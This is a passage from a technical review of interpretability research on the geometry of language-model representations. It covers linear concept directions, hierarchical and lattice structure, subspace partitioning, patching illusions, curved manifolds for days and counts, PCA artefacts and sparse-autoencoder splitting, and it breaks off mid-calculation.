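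Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb endings, capitalisation and translations between languages. For all except thing ⇒ part, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words did. The French ⇒ Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male ⇒ female direction did not. Adding the male ⇒ female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

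These experiments combine a probe with an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than either alone. They cover only the output table and the final hidden state. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also notes that the method needs binary concepts with single-token pairs.

### Animal, mammal, dog

Being an animal has no natural opposite to pair it with. To include such concepts, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give each concept a vector with a definite length. They first centre the output vectors and transform them so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary one. If $g(y)$ is the transformed vector of word $y$, the vector $\ell_w$ for concept $w$ satisfies

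$$\ell_w^\top g(y)=\begin{cases}\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2&\text{if }y\text{ belongs to }w,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every animal word thus counts as equally animal. Otherwise, steering towards animals would also favour some animals over others.

Suppose dog words have the vector (2, 2, 4), other mammals (2, 2, −2), birds (2, −2, 0) and all remaining words (0, 0, 0). The concept vectors are then

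$$\ell_{\text{animal}}=(2,0,0),\quad\ell_{\text{mammal}}=(2,2,0),\quad\ell_{\text{dog}}=(2,2,4).$$

The vectors for animal and mammal are 45° apart, but the step from animal to mammal, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to the animal vector. Likewise, the step from mammal to dog, (0, 0, 4), is perpendicular to the mammal vector. Adding the animal vector to a hidden state raises the logit of every animal word by 4, so it doesn't change the odds of a dog word against a bird word.

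Park and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If $z$ is a subcategory of $w$ and both have such vectors, then

$$\ell_w\perp\ell_z-\ell_w.$$

The hierarchy is additive, so the dog vector is the sum of an animal part, a mammal part and a dog part. Park and colleagues represent a category with several members, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, by the smallest convex shape that contains the members' vectors. For these four members the shape is a tetrahedron with one concept at each corner, and in general it is a **polytope**, a flat-sided shape.

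They tested the theory on the output table of Gemma-2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet with at least 50 words each in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's concept vector from some of its words, then projected other words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for the rest, held-out members of most noun categories averaged near 1, and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

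### How much orthogonality comes for free?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere. Categories of random objects produced similar plots, and so did an untrained output table. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The transformation also pushes the words' vectors apart.

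The post illustrates this with six letters, of which "a", "b" and "c" are "bleggs" and "a" is also a "lant". Suppose the letters' vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for blegg is $(a+b+c)/3$ and the vector for lant is $a$. The inner product of blegg with lant minus blegg is $\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$, so a meaningless hierarchy passes the test. (The post uses the sum $a+b+c$ instead of the average, which gives −2, but the argument works once the scale is right.)

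Park replied on the forum and added controls to the paper. The table gives the results. "Parent" is the larger category and "child" is the smaller one.

| Word vectors | Parent | Do parent and child share training words? | Is the parent perpendicular to child minus parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | True | Yes | Yes |
| Real | Random | Not by design | No |
| Shuffled | True | Yes | Yes |
| Real | True | No | Yes |
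| Shuffled | True | No | No |

High dimension alone does not explain the right angle. If parent and child are unrelated vectors of equal length, they are nearly perpendicular to each other, but the cosine between the parent and child minus parent is about −0.71. Shared training words do produce the right angle without any meaning, as the bleggs show and Park accepts. The last two rows therefore give the decisive comparison, because parent and child share no training words there and only the real vectors keep the right angle.

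The remaining claim is simpler than the geometry suggests. The condition $\ell_w\perp\ell_z-\ell_w$ is equivalent to $\ell_w^\top\ell_z=\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2$, which means that the child vector $\ell_z$ contains the parent vector $\ell_w$ at full strength. For example, the component that marks a word as an animal is also present in mammal words that were not used to estimate it. This is useful evidence about meaning, and it agrees with the test on held-out words.

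The post also objects that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness direction, when opposites should have negative scores. But the theory predicts zero for any word outside a category. In the example above, mammals and birds exclude each other and have perpendicular vectors. Park adds that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When that vector was estimated, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68, so those two vectors are far from perpendicular.

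The evidence for the polytopes is weaker. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so finding one is not evidence of how a model organises concepts. A better test would be whether words cluster at the corners, and Park concedes that they are slightly dispersed in practice.

### Concepts as combinations of thresholds

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, defines concepts by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute $m$, such as "can fly", has a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with vector $v$ has the attribute if $v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m$, which places it on one side of a flat boundary, in a **half-space**. A concept with several attributes is the intersection of their half-spaces:

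$$R(Y)=\{v: v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m\text{ for every }m\in Y\}.$$

Doves can fly, wolves hunt, and eagles do both, so eagles lie in the overlap between the regions for flying and hunting, which represents birds of prey. Adding attributes shrinks the region and makes the concept more specific. The concepts, ordered from general to specific, form a **lattice**, which means any two have a most general concept below both, their *meet*, and a most specific concept above both, their *join*.

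Xiong proves that thresholds on directions always produce a lattice but, as the proof shows, this is a standard result for any table of yes-or-no answers, including a random one. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether the thresholds match real attributes.

Xiong tested five WordNet domains in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o generated the attributes and labelled which objects had them. The animal domain, for example, had 100 attributes and 7,342 animals. Each object's vector was an average of last-layer hidden states over its tokens and synonyms, so the results apply to text vectors rather than the output table. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

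| Task | Fitted directions | Simple averages | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attributes an object has: animals, plants and food | 78–83% | 50–68% | 45–48% |
| Which attributes an object has: events and cognition | 70–75% | 52–68% | 48–50% |
| Which concept includes which: all five domains | 57–77% | 51–67% | 33–51% |

The attribute results are good evidence that many attributes are linearly readable. The inclusion results are weaker. The fitted directions beat simple averages in 14 of 15 comparisons, although the paper claims they did in all 15. The exception was Mistral-7B on plants, where the fitted directions scored 57.1% and the averages scored 60.5%.

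A more basic problem with the evidence for meet and join is that Xiong's formulas for the two appear to be reversed. Suppose "bird" scores 1 for flying and 0 for hunting, while "predator" scores 0 and 1. Their meet, bird of prey, should score 1 on both, so the formula should take the larger score for each attribute. Xiong's formula takes the smaller, giving 0 and 0, and uses the larger for the join. The published examples also look more like lists of similar words than meets or joins. For instance, the meet of "horse" and "zebra" returns "horse", "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra.

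Xiong ran no interventions, so it remains unknown whether the models use these boundaries. The boundaries also do not show the shape of the data, because a hundred half-spaces can divide a featureless ball as easily as a stratified space.

### Dividing the space without labels

All these methods start from concepts that people have chosen. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides all the dimensions of a layer into perpendicular subspaces using only hidden states. Huang and Hahn reason that many features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a", so a model can represent all possible previous tokens in one subspace. Features that occur together, such as the previous token and the topic, need separate subspaces to avoid interference.

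Suppose one group has three feature directions on the floor and another has two on the vertical axis, with at most one feature from each group active at a time. Projected onto the floor, the hidden states fall on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a wall, they mix both groups and spread out over the plane. Huang and Hahn use this difference to find the right division. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), learns a rotation $R$ that minimises

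$$\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{m\neq n}\mathrm{dist}\left((Rh_n)^{(s)},(Rh_m)^{(s)}\right),$$

where $(Rh_n)^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated hidden state $h_n$ that falls in subspace $s$. The method starts with small subspaces of equal size. During training, it merges any two with high mutual information, which means that knowing one part reveals a lot about the other. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it separated the groups almost perfectly.

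Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier studies had located in GPT-2 Small, such as the previous token. As in the MIB tests, they swapped in values from a contrasting input, one subspace at a time, and measured the effect on the model's answer. If one subspace holds the information, it should account for nearly all the effect. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when a single one has all of it. They consider values above 0.6 satisfactory.

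The table shows their published scores, averaged over the five tests. Two columns adjust for subspace size and variance, because a subspace with more of either is likely to have a bigger effect.

| Method | Raw effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA (better of two versions) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
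| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

NDM's lead over clustered SAE features comes almost entirely from the adjusted scores. The adjustment is reasonable because without it, a method could score well by putting everything into one large subspace. However, Huang and Hahn chose NDM's settings using these same five tests, so its scores are probably somewhat too high.

The subspaces often have a consistent meaning. For example, for one occurrence of the token "a" in layer 4, four subspaces respectively represented the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic of licences and permission.

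Huang and Hahn also tested larger models on prompts where the text contradicts facts the model has learned. In one prompt, the text states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must then give the field of his prize. Without intervention, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the answer stated in the text in about 60% of such cases. The researchers then ran the same prompt with an invented name, for which the model has no learned facts, and copied one 256-dimensional subspace of the resulting hidden states into the original run. With this change, the model followed the text every time.

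Inventing only the first name breaks the link to the false claim but leaves the model's own knowledge intact. In that case, copying the same subspace had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the text. Gemma-2-2B also had subspaces that mattered for one source of knowledge and hardly at all for the other.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

A successful swap does not prove that the model normally uses the swapped subspace, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). In the tiny network from the start of this section, a swap can succeed even on a subspace the network does not normally use. Its hidden states are $(x,0,x)$, and its output is twice the second entry plus the third.

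With $x=1$, we can try to make the network behave as if $x$ were 5 by swapping only the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0). The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along that direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times2+1=5$. The network therefore appears to store $x$ along this direction.

But swapping either the first or second entry alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero for every input. Swapping along the combined direction works because the first entry changes with $x$, and the swap carries that change into the second entry, activating a pathway that is normally inactive. The third entry, which normally determines the output, doesn't change.

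Makelov and colleagues also found this effect in real models, both when identifying the right name in a sentence and when recalling facts. They gave an example where subspace patching did work properly, because earlier research had established where the information was. The risk of this effect is greatest for supervised methods such as DAS.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations most people would accept as correct. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. They also credited the examples with advancing the field.

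The two sides disagree mainly about how to define an illusion and how often it occurs. The arithmetic of the example is not in doubt, so a swap needs additional evidence. One check is whether the patched state resembles the hidden states the model normally produces. The state (3, 2, 1) fails this check because in normal states the second entry is zero and the other two are equal.

NDM is less prone to this problem than DAS because it doesn't use the model's answers, so it can't optimise for a direction that changes them. But its swaps still combine parts of two hidden states, and the result may be a state the model would never produce.

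### From single concepts to the whole space

Finding a direction that works for one concept does not rule out any of the candidate shapes. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can still separate Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday from the other days, so a probe for "midweek" would be perfectly accurate even though the week is curved. Similarly, Park and colleagues' results on 957 WordNet categories show that the output table contains many readable directions, but they do not establish what else its vectors contain.

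The evidence for Huang and Hahn's partition is that its subspaces depend little on one another and have distinct effects. The partition also covers every dimension with perpendicular parts, but a partition based on any rotation would do the same. The smallest subspaces have 32 dimensions, enough room for curves, clusters or several unrelated concepts. Huang and Hahn couldn't interpret some of the smaller ones.

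The method applies the same rotation to every hidden state in a layer, so it cannot detect regions with different subspaces. One could test for such regions by fitting separate partitions to, say, computer code and fiction, then comparing the principal angles between their subspaces, as with MFA's regions. Doing the same with two samples of fiction would show how much the angles vary by chance.

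## What have curved manifolds shown about how models organise concepts?

Models often represent concepts with a natural order, such as weekdays, dates and counts, along curves in low-dimensional subspaces. In the best-understood case, a model compares two numbers by rotating one curve onto another. For most other concepts, the evidence is a PCA plot of prompts written to vary that concept, and such a plot can look smooth even when the data are not. These studies also examine one concept at a time, so they do not show the shape of the whole space.

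### A curve inside a flat subspace

A curved concept can lie inside a flat subspace, as a circle lies inside a plane. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. They differ only in the second coordinate, which is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday, so the week needs both directions.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) points out that extra dimensions also let a network compute more with linear maps. If a network stores a quantity $z$ between 0 and 1 along a line, a linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with $z$. If it instead stores $z$ as a point $(z, z^2)$ on a curve, the linear readout $z - z^2$ peaks at $z = 0.5$, so it can detect values near the middle of the range.

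### Features that do not split

Any two ordinary features together fill a plane, so a definition of a two-dimensional feature has to exclude such pairs. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature **reducible** if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

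- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some inputs have $b = 0$ and the rest form a separate distribution. Dog breeds with one direction each are an example.

A feature is **irreducible** if it is not reducible. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are dependent however the axes are rotated. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no line contains more than a negligible share of the data.

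The seven weekdays are harder to classify, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the points. Engels and colleagues therefore give each feature two scores rather than a yes-or-no label. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, and the second is the largest share of points that fits in a thin straight band.

Researchers grouped the atoms of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and rebuilt the hidden states from one cluster at a time. Three clusters showed days, months and twentieth-century years arranged in order around a circle. Days and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral 7B. The researchers had picked out the GPT-2 clusters by eye. Their scores later ranked the days cluster 9th, months 28th and years 15th, but months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The scores support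 the choice of these clusters but would not have singled them out.

Engels and colleagues propose that hidden states are sums of irreducible features that lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. They found few interpretable features with more than one dimension, and they do not know why.

### Changing the day

Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circle in the hidden states does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

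The intervention changed the day in the prompt without changing the text:

1. A probe learned to map the top five principal components of the hidden state at "Monday" to a point on a circle.
2. The researchers moved that point to another day's position.
3. They replaced everything else in the hidden state with its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. In tests on Mistral with other points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

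The probe was flexible enough to create a circle of its own. If the five components varied only with the weekday, a linear map from them could explain about five-sixths of the variance of seven randomly placed targets. A second test is more convincing because it used the two-dimensional plane from the SAE cluster, which makes the probe much less flexible. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new day's logit ended up 2.01 above the original answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the five-component probe.

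These results show that the circle represents which day or month it is, but not that the model adds by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "six months after August" by adding six and eight to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It adds using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the months' period of 12. Moving August to September on the circle would change the answer under either method, because it changes one of the inputs.

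### Counting the characters in a line

Text with a fixed width, such as old emails, has a line break wherever the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so a line break should come next. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the number of characters so far, the line width and the length of the next word.

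Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components. A linear probe on an early layer also predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The probe alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the model represented the count along a single direction.

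Storing 150 counts along a single direction would require some very long vectors to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A rippled curve in six dimensions is a compromise that can keep neighbouring counts apart using vectors of similar length.

The model has a second curve for the line width, which it stores at the line breaks. An attention head compares tokens by applying one matrix to the current hidden state and another to each earlier one, then taking inner products. Before these matrices were applied, the probe directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head applied its matrices, the similarity was close to 1 between each count and a slightly larger width, so the head attends to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

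A circle shows how this can work. If counts and widths both advance by 2° per character, turning the counts by 10° places count 45 on top of width 50. The inner product of count $c$ and width $k$ becomes

$$\cos\left(2^\circ\,(c+5-k)\right),$$

which peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the count and the width were positions on a line, their product $ck$ would keep growing and nothing would mark the end of the line.

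Several heads use different offsets, and their summed outputs give a finer estimate of the space left. Late in the model, this estimate and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. A boundary calculated from averages predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Two interventions support this account. Deleting the count subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where a line break came next. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions, changed whether the model predicted a break.

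The second intervention would work even if the 150 averages were scattered at random, so it does not show that the curve matters. The rotation is better evidence that it does, because one pair of matrices can work for every width only if the counts are regularly arranged. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward only for continuous variables that are already known.

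### Distance along a curve

The distance between two line widths is obvious, but the distance between two colours or dates is less clear. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them. They assume that a continuous one-to-one map sends each value to a vector of length 1, and that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their vectors is a decreasing function of squared distance, $g(d^2)$.

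The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. For small $d$, the cosine is about $1+g'(0)d^2$, so the vectors are about $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$ apart. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem,

$$L(\gamma)=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L(\eta),$$

where $\eta$ is a path through the feature's values, $\gamma$ is the matching path through the vectors and $L$ is length. Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to distance in meaning.

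The straight-line distance between vectors does not have this property. For example, if $g(d^2)=e^{-d^2/2}$, the vectors for two values that differ by 3 are about 1.41 apart, and so are the vectors for two values that differ by 10, although the distances along the curve are 3 and 10.

Tests of the theory used text vectors for dates and colours from an OpenAI embedding model, and GPT-2 hidden states for years, filtered through an SAE. For dates, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distances. The match for colours was weaker. The years appeared in almost perfect order, but recent ones were too far apart. Replacing each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901.

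The result for years is suggestive but not a clean test. Any curve will match some rescaling of the years exactly, and Modell and colleagues chose their rescaling after the plain scale had failed to match. The match counts as evidence only because the formula is simple and there is a plausible reason for it, which is that a model trained in 2019 distinguishes recent years more finely.

### Curves from word counts

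Modell and colleagues assume that similar values have similar vectors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this from how often words occur together. Their proofs concern word2vec and related methods, which learn one fixed vector per word. The inner product of two such vectors approximates

$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

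where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The score is positive for words that appear together more often than chance would predict.

The key assumption is translation symmetry, meaning that the score for two months depends only on the time between them. For example, suppose each season has a score of 2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite season. The vectors $(\sqrt2,0)$, $(0,\sqrt2)$, $(-\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,-\sqrt2)$ for winter, spring, summer and autumn have these inner products and lie on a circle.

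For any evenly spaced cycle, the same symmetry makes every principal component a sine or cosine wave. Up to a constant, word $i$ at position $x_i$ in the cycle has the coordinates

$$\left(a_1\cos k_1x_i,\;a_1\sin k_1x_i,\;a_2\cos k_2x_i,\;a_2\sin k_2x_i,\dots\right).$$

In real text, the amplitudes $a_n$ fall as the frequencies $k_n$ rise, so the first two coordinates form a circle and the later ones add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve.

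These predictions matched vectors trained on Wikipedia. The circle of months also survived when the researchers removed all the co-occurrences between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information. Number words could not replace them. (The plot left out "May", which has other meanings.)

The predictions also match hidden states in larger models, though this has been observed rather than proved. Context can change the geometry. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of the months became more circular in arrangement from layer to layer. *Context Is King* (2026) studies hidden-state rings whose order comes from the prompt rather than the training text. Across eight models, those with a clearer ring were better at identifying neighbours in the imposed order, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

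*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries, including those among musical chords. If the theory is right, any concept whose values co-occur in a regular way is likely to form a curve, whether or not the model uses that curve in its computation.

### Curves from templates

Bhalla and colleagues plotted curved manifolds for days, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they wrote a template, filled its blank with different values and applied PCA to the resulting hidden states. Nearby points had similar meanings in all their plots. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along the other dimension.

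To test whether the shapes affect behaviour, they averaged the hidden states for each value and moved hidden states gradually from one average to another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way. The same happened when the model named a colour from its numerical code or described a temperature in words.

Smooth change is weak evidence for a curve, because a network's output varies continuously with its hidden states. If the logit of "Thursday" relative to "Wednesday" rises steadily from −4 to 4, its probability relative to "Wednesday" rises smoothly from 2% to 98%, even if the two days are isolated points. The straight path between neighbouring days stays within 0.10 of a circle of radius 1, so this test barely distinguishes the curve from the straight line. A path from Monday to Thursday would be more informative. If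 the curve matters, following it should produce Tuesday and Wednesday on the way, whereas the straight path might skip them.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) comes closer to this test. It fits one smooth curve to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and another to its output probabilities, and finds that distances along the two curves roughly agree for weekdays and months. This agreement links the geometry to the model's answers more directly than a smooth transition between two days does.

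The template also determines which variation PCA finds. If a hidden state had 100 independent properties of equal variance in ordinary text, and the weekday were one of them, it would account for 1% of the variance there but all of the variance in a template that fixes the other 99. The plot shows how the model represents weekdays in that sentence, but not how much weekdays matter elsewhere.

The choice of examples can change the dimension of the manifold. Modell and colleagues removed dull and very bright colours, along with some outliers, and found a one-dimensional loop of hues. Bhalla and colleagues let lightness vary and found a two-dimensional surface. The two studies also used different models, but one would expect the choice of colours alone to produce this difference.

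### Curves from PCA

PCA can produce a smooth curve from data that contain none. In a random walk through thousands of dimensions, each step is nearly at right angles to all the others, so the path is a series of sharp corners. Yet *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the walk's projections onto its principal components are waves. The first is half a wave and the second a full one, and plotting them against each other gives a smooth U. For a long walk, these two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance.

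Statisticians have known this shape for decades. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) finds it in the voting records of the US House of Representatives and attributes it to ordered data in which only the distances between nearby points are informative. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Shinn showed in 2023 that noise, smoothness or small shifts can create "phantom oscillations" in PCA. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording's commentary on Shinn's work, warns that the intuitive reading of such patterns can mislead.

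A smooth arc of years or ages therefore shows little more than that neighbouring values have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues' derivation uses much the same mathematics, so a good match between their predicted curves and a PCA plot supports their theory less than it seems to. Removing the co-occurrences between months was a better test because it changed the proposed cause.

A ring of months in calendar order is unlikely to arise by chance. Seven points can appear around a ring in 360 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections, and twelve points in about 20 million. A random walk would not explain the ring either, because it would not bring December back to January. The ring still does not establish a continuous circle, since there may be nothing between the points. Engels and colleagues tested for intermediate positions in Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early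 on Monday". The hidden states for "very early" shifted towards Sunday, and those for "very late" shifted towards Tuesday.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses an explicit test for circles instead of a plot. It reports a circle only if one frequency accounts for at least 30% of the total power and two coordinates each show that frequency more strongly than shuffled data do. The study runs the same search over all frequencies on the shuffled data, which corrects for picking the best frequency in the real data. A similar control would make Bhalla and colleagues' curves more convincing.

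### Many curves in one space

Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds "ubiquitous" in language models, but they chose to study concepts that vary continuously. They are more cautious about the word "manifold" itself, and leave open whether it will remain in use.

Even if all these curves are real, they do not show that the space is stratified. Each comes from projecting or averaging hidden states, which can remove dimensions, just as projecting the two-dimensional surface of a pipe along its length gives a one-dimensional ring. A hidden state whose projection falls on the weekday circle can still vary in many other directions, so the circle does not give the local dimension of the space.

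The curves also combine by addition, as in the earlier torus of weekdays and months. If every hidden state represents the same set of concepts, the sums could form a single smooth, high-dimensional manifold with no strata.

Strata could arise if the strength of a concept varies continuously down to zero. Engels and colleagues found clusters that are closer to cones than circles, because the radius varies with the strength of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues similarly describe a feature manifold as including all its scaled copies, which shrink to the origin. If a weekday cone and a count cone lay in independent subspaces, hidden states with neither concept would form a piece of dimension zero, those with one would form pieces of dimension two, and those with both would form a piece of dimension four. These pieces would meet as strata should, provided that hidden states approach the tips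 of the cones. If a weekday is instead always either fully present or absent, the pieces stay apart. None of these studies measures which is the case.

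## Why do sparse autoencoders split a multi-dimensional concept into many features?

An SAE splits a concept when it can't activate enough atoms at once to span the concept's subspace, or when many specialised atoms give a lower training loss than a few shared ones. Short calculations on idealised data show both effects. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B spread weekdays, years and colours over many atoms, but nobody has measured how much each effect contributes there.

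### Covering a circle

If an SAE can use only one atom per point, with a coefficient of either sign, it needs 16 atoms to reconstruct a circle of radius 1 around the origin to within 0.1, and 158 to reconstruct it to within 0.01. Each atom covers a line through the origin, and a point at an angle $\theta$ from that line is $\sin\theta$ away from it. If $N$ lines are evenly spaced, the points with the largest error lie halfway between two neighboring lines, at a distance of $\sin(90^\circ/N)$. This distance is 0.105 for 15 atoms and 0.098 for 16.

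SAE coefficients are normally non-negative, so each atom covers only half a line. The worst distance becomes $\sin(180^\circ/N)$, and the two figures double to 32 and 315.

If two atoms can be active together, (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct every point exactly, since $(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$ is $\cos\varphi$ times the first plus $\sin\varphi$ times the second. If the coefficients must be non-negative, three atoms 120° apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them.

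A sphere in three dimensions is much harder to cover. With one active atom and an error of 0.1, each atom covers two opposite caps that together make up 0.5% of the surface, so the dictionary needs at least 200 atoms. With two active atoms, each pair covers a band around the sphere that makes up 10% of the surface, so the dictionary needs at least ten pairs, which is the number that five atoms form.

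| Shape | Active atoms (coefficients of either sign) | Atoms for an error of 0.1 | Atoms for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 16 | 158 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 1 | at least 200 | at least 20,000 |
| Sphere | 2 | at least 5 | at least 15 |
| Sphere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### The general bound

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this argument to any dimension. Suppose a concept spans a subspace of dimension $d$, its values lie at distance $t$ from the origin, and at most $k$ atoms may be active, with $k<d$. The number of atoms needed to keep every value within $\varepsilon$ is then at least

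$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a ten-dimensional concept and one active atom, halving the error multiplies the bound by $2^9=512$. With five active atoms it only doubles, and with ten a basis rebuilds everything.

The bound follows from comparing areas. A dictionary of $N$ atoms has at most $kN^k$ groups of up to $k$ atoms. The points within $\varepsilon$ of a group's span form a band whose area is at most proportional to $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. Together the bands must cover the concept, so $N^k$ must grow at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-k}$. Taking the $k$-th root gives the bound.

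The bound's main assumption is that the concept's values fill some patch of the sphere of radius $t$ in its subspace. A circle in a plane meets this condition, but the seven weekdays do not, and seven atoms can reconstruct them exactly. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't meet it either, because a curve in six dimensions has no area on a five-dimensional sphere. With one active atom, the number of atoms needed to cover such a curve grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, not as $1/\varepsilon^5$, so the bound's steepest growth doesn't apply to most of the curved concepts found so far.

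The bound also weakens when several concepts are active. Dalili and Mahdavi extend it to sums of up to $s$ concepts, each of length at most $t$, with noise of length at most $\eta$ and cosines of at most $\mu$ between different concepts' subspaces. They replace the permitted error $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon+\eta+\mu st$. For ten concepts of length 1 with $\mu=0.05$, the last term alone is 0.5, so the bound grows very little as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The extended bound also requires the total number of active atoms to be smaller than the dimension of the concept being analyzed. An SAE with 64 active atoms does not meet that condition for a two-dimensional ring of weekdays.

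### Why an L1 penalty favours extra atoms

An SAE may split a concept even when it could activate a full basis. Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a dictionary $D$ and a hidden state $h$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\lVert h-Da\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

Suppose $\lambda=0.1$ and $h$ is the diagonal vector (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1.

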